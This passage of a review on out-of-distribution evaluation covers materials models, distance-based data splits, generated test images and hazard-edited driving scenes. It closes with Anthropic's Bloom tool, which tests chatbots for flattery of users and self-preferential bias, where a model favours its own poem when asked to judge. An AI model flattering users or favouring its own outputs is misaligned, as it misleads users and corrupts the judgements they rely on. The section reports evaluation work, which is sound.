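where y is the correct value, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the mean of the correct values in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always answers with the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Suppose three compounds have energies of −3, −2 and −1 electronvolts per atom. Predictions of −2.9, −2 and −1.1 give an R² of 1 − 0.02 / 2 = 0.99. Predictions of −2, −1 and 0 give 1 − 3 / 2 = −0.5, although they put the compounds in exactly the right order.

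Most models did well on materials containing an element that was absent from their training data. On Materials Project, ALIGNN, a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out one element. Boosted trees, a much simpler method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, exceeded 0.95 in 68% of them. With an ordinary random split, R² was 0.996 for ALIGNN and 0.979 for boosted trees.

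The failures were mainly on nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine. Much of the error was systematic. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions had a Pearson correlation with the correct values of 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. A team could therefore use it to rank oxygen compounds despite its poor R².

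The models could handle new elements because most receive a description of each element, such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so magnesium is a new combination of familiar properties. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a written description of the crystal, doesn't receive these element descriptions, and a missing element is just a word it didn't see in training. It ranked third of five models on the random split of Materials Project but last in most of the one-element tests. The same test can therefore be easy for one model and hard for another because they represent their input differently.

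Leaving out a symmetry class made for an even easier test. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every *space group*, the finest of the three symmetry classifications. A slight stretch turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one, so a training set without cubic crystals still contains almost cubic structures.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

To find out why so many tests were easy, Li and colleagues checked where the test materials lay relative to the training data. A model *interpolates* when it predicts for items that lie among the training examples and *extrapolates* when it predicts for items beyond them. With one variable, the difference is easy to see. A model trained on temperatures of 0 to 30 degrees interpolates at 17 and extrapolates at 45. But a material has hundreds of features, so a new value for one of them, such as the element, doesn't show whether the material as a whole lies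 outside the training data.

Li and colleagues took the list of numbers a model uses to represent each material and reduced it to two, so each material could be plotted as a point on a plane. They then estimated the density of training materials around each test material, and counted the test material as covered if that density was above a fixed threshold.

| Materials left out | Database | Share of test materials in covered regions |
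|---|---|---|
| Containing an element from period 5 | Materials Project | 93% |
| Five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Containing magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

Predictions had an R² above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds in covered regions and near 0 for the rest. All five tests are OOD, but only the last two mainly test extrapolation.

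This explains the results well, but the check has weaknesses. Reducing the data to two dimensions distorts distances, and the threshold has to be chosen. For ALIGNN, the map also comes from the same network whose errors it is used to explain. Density predicted average error better than it predicted the error on a particular material.

The distinction affects what a team would conclude about collecting more data. Researchers had presented success on materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models. On these materials, ALIGNN's error fell steadily as the training set grew, and it was lower than the error on ordinary test materials. When fluorine was the missing element, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 materials increased the error. For hydrogen in OQMD, going from 10,000 to a million training materials increased the error fivefold, because the model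 overestimated more strongly. Longer training also did not help on the hard tests. In the journal version (2025), Li and colleagues again describe the effect of more data or training time on these tests as limited or adverse.

A model that does well on easy tests, such as those that leave magnesium or cubic crystals out of the training data, may still do poorly on later materials. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) had already shown that models trained on the 2018 version of Materials Project could do far worse on new compounds in the 2021 version.

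### Categories that make little difference

Other materials researchers have found that the difficulty of a category test depends on how the categories are defined. In *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used laboratory measurements of the band gap, a property that determines whether a material suits a solar cell or an LED. Leaving out chemical systems (particular sets of elements) gave the easiest category test, probably because the same elements still appeared in other training compounds. The hardest tests left out whole material families or groups of the periodic table. Silicides and antimonides were generally the most difficult families, but both had few samples.

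*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) applied 15 such rules, including "nitride", "oxide" and "cubic", to five material properties and four types of neural network. For each rule, the smaller group became the OOD test set. Excluding groups that were too small left 264 combinations of property, network and rule. The error was higher on the OOD materials than on ordinary test materials in only 153 of them (58%).

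They also tested 15 detectors that use the networks' representations to identify unfamiliar materials, for instance by measuring the distance to the nearest training examples. The best had a mean AUROC of 0.531, hardly better than guessing. For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on examples from both groups couldn't separate them. Yu and colleagues conclude that detectors developed for images don't transfer to materials. The scores may also be low because many of these categories are hardly unfamiliar to the networks. Where the error did rise, the detector based on the most similar training material tended to do better when the rise was larger (R² = 0.45).

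However, a network can be wrong about a material even when its representation places that material close to the training data. A network can predict a crystal's stiffness partly from its density and discard details of its composition. Yu and colleagues found that the groups could differ substantially in composition even when the network's representation no longer showed the difference. If the discarded details matter for a new material, the prediction may be wrong despite the short distance.

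### Splitting by distance

A program can also use distance to make the split in the first place, so that nobody has to name a category. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, did this for hate-speech detection. Detectors tend to learn particular slurs or targets, but datasets often lack the information about authors and topics that a category split would need. The researchers used 22,317 posts from Reddit and 20,148 from Twitter and Gab, a collection called HateXplain. The method has six steps:

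1. *Set aside* 10% of the posts as an independent test set.
2. *Fine-tune* a language model, meaning that an already trained model learns the specific task, here labelling the remaining posts as hateful or not.
3. *Extract* the model's representation of each post, the list of numbers in the last layer that summarises the text.
4. *Compress* this list, for example to 50 numbers. One way is to add a narrow layer that forces the model to keep only what it needs for the task.
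5. *Cluster* the posts with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each post to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its posts, and repeats the last two operations until little changes. The program tries every k from 3 to 50.
6. *Assign* clusters to the test part until it holds 10% of the remaining posts, with the same proportions of each label as the training part.

Züfle and colleagues describe two versions of the last step. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT selects whole clusters whose label counts add up to the required totals, wherever the clusters lie. If no combination fits exactly, it fills the gap with posts from another cluster. CLOSEST-SPLIT starts with the cluster farthest from all the others and adds its neighbours while they fit. It then completes the test set with the individual posts nearest to a test centre.

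### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose there are 100 posts, 40 hateful and 60 normal, and a model represents each by two numbers. K-means groups the posts into five clusters. The test set needs 10 posts, 4 hateful and 6 normal.

| Cluster | Centre | Hateful | Normal | SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT | CLOSEST-SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 3 | 44 | Training | Training |
| B | (4, 0) | 32 | 8 | Training | Training, except one post |
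| C | (2, −1) | 1 | 3 | Test | Training |
| D | (2, 6) | 3 | 3 | Test | Test |
| E | (3, 5) | 1 | 2 | Training | Test |

SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT chooses C and D because together they contain 4 hateful posts (1 + 3) and 6 normal ones (3 + 3). No other combination of whole clusters gives these totals.

CLOSEST-SPLIT begins with D, the cluster whose centre is farthest from the other four on average, at a distance of 5.3. This example uses straight-line distance, whereas Züfle and colleagues compare the directions of the centres. CLOSEST-SPLIT then adds the nearest cluster, E, which brings the test part to 4 hateful and 5 normal posts. Adding another whole cluster would make the test part too big, so it takes one normal post from the edge of B.

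The two splits differ in the distance from each test cluster to its nearest training cluster. Under SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT, this distance is √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 for D, because E stays in training, and 2.2 for C. Under CLOSEST-SPLIT, it is 6.3 for D and 5.1 for E. With real data, one can compare nearest-neighbour distances with those under a random split, as Guo and colleagues did for molecules. If the distances are about the same, the new split has not made the test items less familiar, at least in that representation.

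A category split can fail this check. Suppose 10 of the 100 posts came from one website and were scattered across A and B. Holding out that website would put all its posts in the test set, but each would still have close neighbours in the training set.

### Scores on the hate-speech splits

Züfle and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). On Reddit, four language models scored about 82% for hateful posts under a random split, but mostly between 0 and 25% under CLOSEST-SPLIT. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT also lowered the scores, by amounts that varied with the random starting point of the clustering. On HateXplain, which labels posts as hateful, offensive or normal, F1 averaged over the labels was 60% to 66% under a random split. CLOSEST-SPLIT reduced it by about 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below.

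A training part with too little variety could have caused this, so Züfle and colleagues also tested the models on the 10% of HateXplain they had set aside. Models trained on the CLOSEST-SPLIT training part did about as well there as models trained on random data, which shows that they had learned the task. The paper calls these posts external test data in one place, but they come from the same dataset as the rest, so the comparison can't show whether CLOSEST-SPLIT predicts performance on another website or in another year. The researchers advise against treating CLOSEST-SPLIT scores as representative of real use and expect them to be too low.

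The test posts may also be hard for a reason other than novelty. In one split of HateXplain, they formed a cluster between the regions of normal and hateful posts, with all three labels mixed. The model that produced the map had already learned from these posts' labels in step 2 and still hadn't separated them by label. Some of the posts may be ambiguous, and a human review could show how much of the drop comes from doubtful labels.

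Züfle and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation but found none that held for both datasets. On HateXplain, scores fell more when the test posts shared fewer words with the training posts (r = −0.51). On Reddit, the only significant correlation was with hate keywords that were rare in the training data (r = 0.47). A handwritten rule based on either pattern would have missed the other. Letting a model's representation define the split avoids this problem, but it also makes it hard to say what a model that fails the test is bad at.

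### Distance splits and newly collected text

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared test splits with new data, which the hate-speech work did not do. They took seven language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and sorting news headlines by topic, and split each dataset randomly, by length and by distance. The length split put the longest sentences in the test set. The distance split put the nearest neighbours of a random example in the test set, so that a whole region was missing from training. They then tested the models on new samples that users would expect them to handle, such as tweets from the next day or headlines from a later year.

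| Split | Tasks on which it was too optimistic | Mean squared difference from the new-sample score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7 of 7 | 0.030 |
| Long sentences | 5 of 7 | 0.015 |
| Distance | 4 of 7 | 0.011 |

The distance split came closest on average to the scores on new text, but it overestimated some and underestimated others. Each score is the share of a random guesser's errors that the model avoided. For detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the score was 0.81 under the random split, 0.71 under the distance split and 0.45 on new text. For predicting emojis, it was −0.04 under the distance split, which is worse than guessing, and 0.09 on new tweets.

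Even a split designed to be nearly the worst possible was too easy for four tasks. The new samples came from similar sources, so the change was mild, but no split of older text can contain next year's names and events. In the Merck drug data, results from splits that held out whole clusters were also close on average to results on later compounds, but they were unreliable for individual datasets.

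Søgaard and colleagues also give an example in which a random split would lead to the wrong choice of model. Under a random split, a part-of-speech tagger scored 0.962 with an extra layer and 0.952 without it. On new text, it scored 0.927 with the layer and 0.930 without it. The researchers don't say which version would have scored higher under the distance split, so it remains unclear whether that split helps in choosing between models.

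### Moving the method to other data

The distance method is very easy to apply to other kinds of data. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a software library with 31 ways of splitting data, including both methods from the hate-speech work. The library accepts any data that a program can turn into lists of numbers. Holding out whole clusters lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 20.0 points on 12 classification datasets of text, images and sound. These drops are much smaller than those for hate speech, possibly because Larson and Shah used general-purpose representations. Züfle and colleagues had found that their splits were very difficult only if they first fine-tuned the model on the task.

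A large distance doesn't always make a test hard, however. One of the library's methods split a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, and a classifier could tell the training sentences from the test sentences with an AUROC of 0.995. Yet the model's accuracy didn't fall. The method had separated short sentences from long ones, averaging 7.2 and 15.3 words, and the model handled both equally well. Larson and Shah therefore recommend reporting how dissimilar the two parts are along with the accuracy on each. They also warn that with 31 methods to choose from, it is easy to find a split that makes a particular model look bad.

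A different representation can produce a different split from the same data. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) criticises earlier cluster splits of materials because they used descriptions of the whole crystal. Two crystals can differ overall but contain the same local arrangements of atoms, which graph networks learn from. The paper therefore clusters materials by the surroundings of their atoms. This method needs no categories, but it still relies on an expert because choosing the representation took knowledge of both materials and models.

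### Recognising attributes of unfamiliar objects

Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Splits Are Equal*, compared splits by distance with splits by human categories. Their data has images and a list of attributes, such as "has four legs", for each of 1,854 kinds of object. A model that learns this attribute from dogs and horses may get cats right just by recognising mammals, a shortcut that testing it on chairs would expose.

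The researchers split the objects in five ways. To detect shortcuts, they measured whether models did best on attributes concentrated in one broad category, such as mammals or containers. A correlation near zero suggests little reliance on such categories. The table gives F1 scores for SigLIP, an image model, in points above random guessing.

| How the program grouped objects | Score | Correlation with broad categories |
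|---|---|---|
| Not at all (random split) | 45.0 | 0.37 |
| Similar pairs named by a language model | 43.7 | 0.36 |
| Most similar representations | 42.8 | 0.36 |
| K-means clusters of representations | 39.9 | 0.12 |
| Broad categories chosen by people | 32.1 | 0.06 |

The language model's pairs, such as cup and mug, were sensible but covered only 12% of the objects, so many other similar objects ended up on opposite sides of the split. Clustering put every object in a group and removed most of the apparent shortcut without human labels.

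The human categories made the hardest test here, but most human categories in the materials study made easy ones. This seems to be because all mammals look somewhat alike and share many attributes, so leaving them out removes a whole region of similar objects. Magnesium compounds, by contrast, are spread among other compounds that resemble them.

The model that supplies the representation may also be at a disadvantage on the resulting split. Fircă and colleagues made the clusters with the image network Swin-V2, which lost 8.9 points compared with the random split, while three other networks lost between 5.0 and 5.7. But Swin-V2 also lost the most with the human categories, which don't depend on any network, so it may be worse at this task in general. Züfle and colleagues tested this more directly by exchanging splits between their four language models. Each split was hard for all four, but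 slightly harder for the model that had produced it. Comparisons between models should therefore use a representation from a model that isn't being compared.

### Programs with unfamiliar code or behaviour

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by calculating distances without the model under test. They generated about 7 million small arithmetic programs, each with up to six operations, such as addition or taking a sine. The model is given 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write a program that maps each input to its output. The oracle is simple because a computer can run the program and compare the outputs.

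Each program has a place on two maps. One describes the structure of its code, based on small pieces of its syntax tree, and the other its behaviour, based on the shape of the curve it produces. On each map, Voigt and colleagues drew a boundary around the centre that enclosed 80% of the programs. They trained a model on some of the programs inside the boundary, then tested it on other programs inside it and on programs outside it.

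| Map | Solved at first attempt, inside | Solved at first attempt, outside |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Code structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

The success rate fell by about 30% on unfamiliar code but did not change on unfamiliar behaviour, although both splits were OOD and used the same geometric rule. A team that had measured distance only by behaviour would have concluded that its model extrapolates perfectly.

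Voigt and colleagues also measured the distance from each test program to its nearest training program. When the test programs came from a different distribution than the training programs, those the model solved were closer on average than those it failed. When both came from the same broadly sampled distribution, there was almost no difference. Nearest-neighbour distance therefore helps explain failures under a shift, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a model will solve a particular problem.

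This experiment also covers an unusually complete range of conditions, because the researchers could list every program their small language allowed. Researchers can't do the same for hateful posts or stable materials. A distance split of an existing collection can isolate a group of unusual examples that users will never encounter and, like any split, it leaves out whatever the collection lacks.

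## Test images made by generative models

A generative model can produce images that no collection contains, such as a bench standing in a swimming pool. The user types a description, which also serves as the label, so an image requested as a bench is labeled "bench". Nobody has to take or annotate photographs, and a team can move to a new subject by changing the description. But the label is wrong if the image doesn't show what the user asked for.

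### From prompt to labelled picture

Most of these test sets come from a *diffusion model* such as Stable Diffusion. Its developers add random noise to captioned images and train a network to predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise and gives the network a description of the desired image, called a *prompt*. The network predicts the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat, often dozens of times. Because the prediction depends on the prompt, the noise gradually becomes a picture that matches it. Starting from different random noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

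Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, used Stable Diffusion to build a test set for object recognition. They combined 113 kinds of object with lists of backgrounds, textures and materials from an existing dataset:

| What varies | Options | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A backpack in the wheat field |
| Texture | 47 | A knitted backpack |
| Material | 32 | A backpack made of leather |

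Each prompt changes only one of the three, which gives 113 × (468 + 47 + 32) = 61,811 combinations. People supplied the lists and sentence patterns, and a program combined them into prompts.

The resulting pool of images was too easy to be a useful test. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognised 94% to 96% of the objects in it, compared with 75% in ordinary ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the images that four reference models (three versions of CLIP and a standard ResNet-50) all got wrong.

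Graduate students then checked the remaining images, followed by 679 paid online workers, who said whether they could recognise the object and whether someone could use it as that object. Each batch contained an obviously correct image, an obviously wrong one and two repeated images, and the researchers discarded the answers of workers who failed on any of these. The final set, ImageNet-D, has 4,835 images. The reference models recognised at least 111,000 other generated images, so ImageNet-D is at most about 4% of all the images generated.

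### What the accuracy drops measure

Models did very badly on the selected images. ResNet-101's accuracy, for example, fell from 67.7% on ImageNet to 12.6% on ImageNet-D. Some mistakes suggest that models rely on the background. For instance, CLIP classified a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket.

However, the drop is mostly due to how the images were selected. Zhang and colleagues also selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way, keeping those that the reference models got wrong, and tested three other models on them. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

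| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (another version) | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVa | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

They concluded that generated images are about as good as real ones at exposing failures that different models share. But the table also shows that accuracy can drop sharply without strange backgrounds or materials, since ordinary photographs chosen in the same way were even harder. Comparing benches in pools with benches in parks before any selection would better measure the effect of a swimming pool. CLIP's 96% accuracy on the unselected backgrounds suggests the effect would be small for that model.

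Scores aren't comparable across different kinds of model either. LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 answer in words, so the researchers gave them two options, the correct object and the wrong one that CLIP ranked highest. CLIP had to choose from a much longer list. LLaVa did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The reference models score zero by construction, so the test can't show how they compare with other models.

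Some evidence suggests that training on generated images can help a model classify real photographs. Zhang and colleagues gave a small network extra training on generated images that the reference models had recognised. Its accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with unusual backgrounds, rose from 21.5% to 26.1%. The same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it only to 24.8%. Training methods that help with formula-based corruptions didn't help on ImageNet-D. DeepAugment reduced the mean corruption error from 81.7 to 70.3, but accuracy on ImageNet-D fell from 10.2% to 9.4%.

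Trying every prompt is feasible only because each prompt varies one thing. Combining all the backgrounds, textures and materials would give about 80 million prompts. A program can instead search the combinations for failures, using the results of earlier prompts to choose the next ones, much as SiMOOD searches through pairs of image faults. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work by Metzen and colleagues on rare pairs of attributes, such as an unusual colour in an unusual place. Searching combinations can find failures that varying one thing at a time would miss, but it also tends to collect pictures that don't match their prompts.

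### How selection concentrates label errors

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images and 200 of them don't show the requested object. A model gets 5% of the other 9,800 wrong, which is 490 images. If every mislabelled image also counts as an error, the set of "hard" images contains 490 + 200 = 690 items, and 200 / 690 = 29% of them are mislabelled. The original pool had only 2%. In general, if a share m of the pool is mislabelled and the model errs on a share e of the rest, the mislabelled share after selection is

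m / (m + e(1 − m))

Requiring several models to fail further raises the share of faulty images among those kept, just as faulty images distort a strong model's score more than a weak one's. If four models all fail on only 1% of the sound images, the share is 67%. Selecting images this way makes the test harder but also makes human checking more necessary. The online workers who checked ImageNet-D had 91% agreement, so some doubtful images may remain. Their instructions were also generous, since an object could count as a chair if someone could sit on it.

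Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, provide figures from a real generator. Their test set applies 14 changes, such as heavy snow, fog or a cartoon style, at adjustable strengths. For each kind of object and each change, they trained an *adapter*, a set of numbers that a program adds to the weights of Stable Diffusion:

new weights = original weights + s × adapter

With s = 0 the picture is unchanged, and as s rises to 2.5 the same scene becomes snowier or more cartoonish.

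To check how often the intended object was still clearly visible, they took 17,796 images with snow or a cartoon style. They set aside 15,059 that classifiers recognised easily, and two people looked at each of the other 2,737. The object was not clearly shown in 1,621 of these. So 59% of the hard images had a doubtful label, compared with 9% of the whole pool, assuming that the easy images were all labelled correctly. This is the same effect as in the invented example, but larger.

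Label errors also became more common as the change grew stronger:

| Strength (s) | Images not clearly showing the object |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 7.6% |
| 2.5 | 28.9% |

Without a check that each image still contains the object, part of the measured drop in accuracy would come from the generator failing to draw it. For example, a model could appear to fail in heavy snow because the image no longer contained the fox it was meant to recognize.

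Dünkel and colleagues automated the check with a filter that compares each image with a description of the object and with the unchanged version of the image. It removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the object and 12% of the good ones. A filter that used only the description removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good images were difficult, so removing them made a classifier look more robust than it was.

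The final set has 192,168 of the original 420,000 images. People checked a sample of 300 and found three that showed the wrong thing. That 1% is low enough for measuring average accuracy, but it would rise if someone selected for failure again. If a model gets 5% of the correctly labelled images wrong, a set of only its errors would be 17% mislabelled.

### Hazards edited into road scenes

A generative model can also edit a real photograph. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used this to test driving models that take in camera images, write out their reasoning and plan a path for the next six seconds. They picked 66 real scenes from Germany and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro add one hazard to each, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. The road, lighting and other traffic stay the same,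 so any sensible change in the planned path should be due to the hazard.

The prompt can't serve as the label here because the correct answer is a manoeuvre, and no human driver's response to the invented cyclist exists. Foutter and colleagues therefore use a judge model, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the oracle. It receives the original and edited pictures, the driving model's response to each, and plots of the two paths and speeds. The researchers don't tell the judge what they added, so it must find the hazard by comparing the pictures. This way, they don't have to assume that the edit matches the request.

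The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points for the reasoning, for the path, and for whether both fit together and respond to the hazard. Only a 2 counts as a success. Its instructions are to accept any logical reaction, such as braking or steering away, even if it isn't the best one.

The ideas for the hazards came from a list made by people. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the self-driving company Waymo searched its driving records for rare situations. It defines 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and objects on the road such as animals or furniture. In a trial, an automatic search using rules and language models selected 6,888 miles from 6.4 million miles of driving. Human reviewers kept about 30% of what such searches found, so the rare situations make up roughly 0.03% of driving.

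Foutter and colleagues drew on this list for their kinds of hazard. Unlike their edited scenes, Waymo's dataset contains situations that really happened, and its validation scenes include expert ratings of three possible paths on a scale from 0 to 10. Those ratings measure driving quality much better than a judge that checks only for a reaction. Running the same models on both sets would test how well results on the edited scenes predict results on real ones.

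Foutter and colleagues trained a planner to keep its reasoning consistent with its visual input and actions. It fully succeeded in 7.6% of the edited scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model. They report a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three and could easily be due to chance.

The paper describes the scores as a directional signal, not a measure of driving competence. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, so a model might fail because the edited image differed from its training images, even if it would detect a real cyclist. The planned paths were also never driven, so the scores don't show whether a model's reaction would have prevented a collision.

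The consistency-trained planner changed its path appropriately in 32% of scenes but identified the hazard in its reasoning in only 18%, so some of the path changes may have had nothing to do with the hazard. Because every edit adds a danger, the test doesn't measure how often a harmless edit, such as a parked car in a driveway, would also have changed the path. Gemini is both editor and judge, and it may overlook flaws in the kind of picture it tends to make.

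### Telling real images from generated ones

In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) tested whether a program can easily tell generated images from real ones, and whether scores on the generated images can be informative even if it can. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A language model that can read images wrote a caption for each photograph, and four recent image generators drew 32,200 new pictures from the captions. The real and generated images therefore showed roughly the same things.

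A classifier trained to distinguish generated images from real ones was almost always right, even though many of the generated images look photorealistic to people. Odunlami and colleagues then trained 90 networks of different designs on the images from each generator and tested them on both generated and real images. Networks that made more mistakes on generated images also made more on real ones. The relationship was strongest for the generator Qwen-Image, with an r² of 0.92.

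Both results can hold because the two tasks can depend on different features. Suppose each image has content c, such as the animal's shape, and a trace t, which is 1 for generated images, whose pixels contain a faint pattern, and 0 for real ones. A program that uses only t can separate the two groups perfectly. A classifier g(c) that distinguishes cats from bears by shape doesn't use t, so a bear half hidden by grass is equally hard to classify in either group. If both groups have the same mix of content, the classifier's error rate is the same on both.

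The trace can still make test results misleading if a classifier uses it. For example, a classifier could answer g(c) on generated images (t = 1) and the opposite on real ones (t = 0). If g is wrong on 1% of images, this classifier is wrong on 1% of generated images and 99% of real ones. Odunlami and colleagues built a network like this by training it on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. It misclassified 0.5% of the generated images and 99.25% of the real ones. They consider it almost impossible for ordinary training to produce such a network, but testing on generated images alone could not rule it out.

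They also prove a guarantee for classifiers whose scores can't change abruptly. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for image x, positive for one label and negative for the other, and let L be the most that the score can change per unit of distance between images. If f(x) = 2 and L = 4, every image within 2 / 4 = 0.5 of x gets the same answer. The same calculation for the true label gives a second radius, and the smaller of the two defines a safe region around x. If the classifier is correct on a generated image, it is also correct on every real image in that image's safe region. The classifier's error on real images can exceed the lowest possible error by at most the share of real images that lie outside all the safe regions. Nobody knows how quickly the true label changes across photographs, so a developer can't calculate this share. But the proof shows how generated images can be useful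 even if they can be told apart from real ones.

The results from the 90 networks are only indirect evidence about generated test sets. All of the networks had trained on generated images, so the real images were the shifted test. A developer who uses ImageNet-D takes a network trained on real images and tests it on generated ones. The networks also varied widely in design, so differences in general quality may explain part of the agreement between the two tests. The generated pictures showed cats and bears in the same situations as the originals, so the correlation is little evidence of whether performance on generated snow predicts performance in real snow.

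Dünkel and colleagues compared generated and real weather, but with only one network, trained on photographs of ten common kinds of object. Its accuracy stayed near 95% in mild generated weather and fell only at higher strengths. On real photographs it scored 70% in snow, 66% in rain and 63% in fog, lower than at any strength of the generated weather. Fog was the hardest in both the generated and real images, but there were only 24 real fog photographs.

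They suspect that the real photographs were harder partly for other reasons, such as poor image quality and partly hidden objects. If so, the generated images may better isolate the effect of weather. Results on them would still overestimate performance outdoors, where bad weather and partly hidden objects occur together.

### What the generator has learned to draw

A generator can combine familiar things in new ways, but it draws on its own training data. Dünkel and colleagues noticed that their adapters seemed more reliable for the ten common objects than for ImageNet classes in general. They suggest that these objects appeared more often in the training data of Stable Diffusion and CLIP, though they didn't measure this. If they are right, generated tests are least dependable for the rare objects that existing collections also lack.

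Gaps in a generator's coverage can hide large errors. Suppose a generator covers 90% of the situations that a model will meet, and the model gets 2% of those wrong. Its overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.8%, if it gets everything else right, to 11.8%, if it gets everything else wrong. More images from the same generator wouldn't narrow the range.

Improving a generator's coverage of a subject takes real data. When Dünkel and colleagues generated pictures from plain prompts with class names, a ResNet-50 recognised 68% of them. They then used real ImageNet photographs to teach the generator a new "word" for each class, and the figure rose to 74%. Training the 1,400 adapters took another 2,000 GPU hours. Moving the method to a new subject can therefore require real photographs and substantial computation as well as new prompts.

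Medical imaging is likely to be especially difficult for a general-purpose generator. Its training data probably includes far fewer mammograms than pictures of dogs, and very few examples of any rare disease. The prompt "early tumour" is a poor label if the generator can't depict one accurately. Radiologists would have to check the images, whereas online workers can check pictures of everyday objects such as benches. This would use up some of the radiologists' time that generated images were meant to save.

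Generators made for a medical task may do better. Odunlami and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network learned to outline the parts of the brain from synthetic scans alone. This suggests that synthetic scans can be useful for training, but it doesn't show whether scores on them would predict scores on real scans.

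## Test scenarios written by a language model from a description

A language model can write a test situation as easily as an image generator can draw a bench in a swimming pool. To test whether a chatbot flatters its users, a developer could have the model write a hundred new conversations from a one-paragraph description of flattery, and no earlier model would have trained on them. An image prompt also labels the resulting image, but the description of flattery only states what to look for. A person or a program still has to read each conversation and decide whether the chatbot flattered the user.

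*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool of this kind from the AI company Anthropic. Language models both write and grade the tests.

### The four stages of Bloom

One behaviour that Gupta and colleagues tested is *self-preferential bias*, where a model that should judge neutrally favours an option because it is its own. For example, a user might show a model four poems, mention that the model wrote one of them, and ask which is best. Bloom builds a test of this in four stages:

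1. *Understanding.* A model reads the description of the bias, along with any example conversations, and writes a longer account of how the bias shows itself and why it matters.
2. *Ideation.* A model turns this account into scenarios, such as a school poetry competition with four finalists. Each scenario sets out the situation, the person asking, the tested model's standing instructions and any tools it can use.
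3. *Rollout.* Another model acts out the scenario. It writes the teacher's message with the four poems, sends it to the tested model and records the reply. In longer tests it continues as the user for many turns and invents the results of any tools that the tested model calls. It stops at a turn limit or once the behaviour has appeared.
4. *Judgment.* A judge model reads the transcript and scores the presence of the behaviour from 1 to 10. It can also score other qualities, such as the realism of the scenario. A further model then writes a report on the whole set.

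A score of 7 or more usually counts as an occurrence, and the share of transcripts that reach it is the *elicitation rate*. If 20 of 50 transcripts score at least 7, the rate is 40%.

That number should be compared with a chance baseline, because Gupta and colleagues count every choice of the model's own option as bias, whatever the reason. If all four poems were equally good, an unbiased model that always answered would pick its own 25% of the time. They accept this because chance should affect all the models they compare equally, but some models decline to answer. When Claude Sonnet 4 had more room to reason, its rate fell mainly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and refused to judge its own entry.

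### What people still supply

The user writes the description in a configuration file called the *seed*, optionally with example conversations, and chooses the models, the number of scenarios and the length of the conversations. The user then generates a small sample, reads it and revises the seed until the scenarios test the intended behaviour. Gupta and colleagues call this the most hands-on phase. They designed and generated tests of four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models.

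To use Bloom in another application domain, a user mostly needs to write a different description. For example, a shop could test whether its chatbot promises refunds that company policy forbids, without changing the code. In the current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, three commands set up a built-in behaviour, write the scenarios and run the test.

Bloom is less suitable for questions with an objectively correct answer, such as whether a difficult mathematical solution is right, because the judge may not be able to tell. Bloom also simulates the tools' results, so in the refund example it could show that the chatbot tried to issue a refund, but not what the shop's real payment system would have done.

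Bloom, unlike an image corruption program, produces different scenarios each time it runs, even from the same seed. The conversations also depend on the tested model's replies. For single-message tests, users can fix the wording so that every model gets the same question.

### Bloom and Petri

Anthropic had released a related tool, Petri, two months earlier. The user describes a situation, and an *auditor* model explores it with the tested model. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, and a judge scores the transcripts for many behaviours. Petri is meant for discovering problems, whereas Bloom measures how often a known problem occurs across many scenarios. A team might use Petri to find that a model praises its own poems, then use Bloom to compare the rate across models or check whether new training has lowered it.

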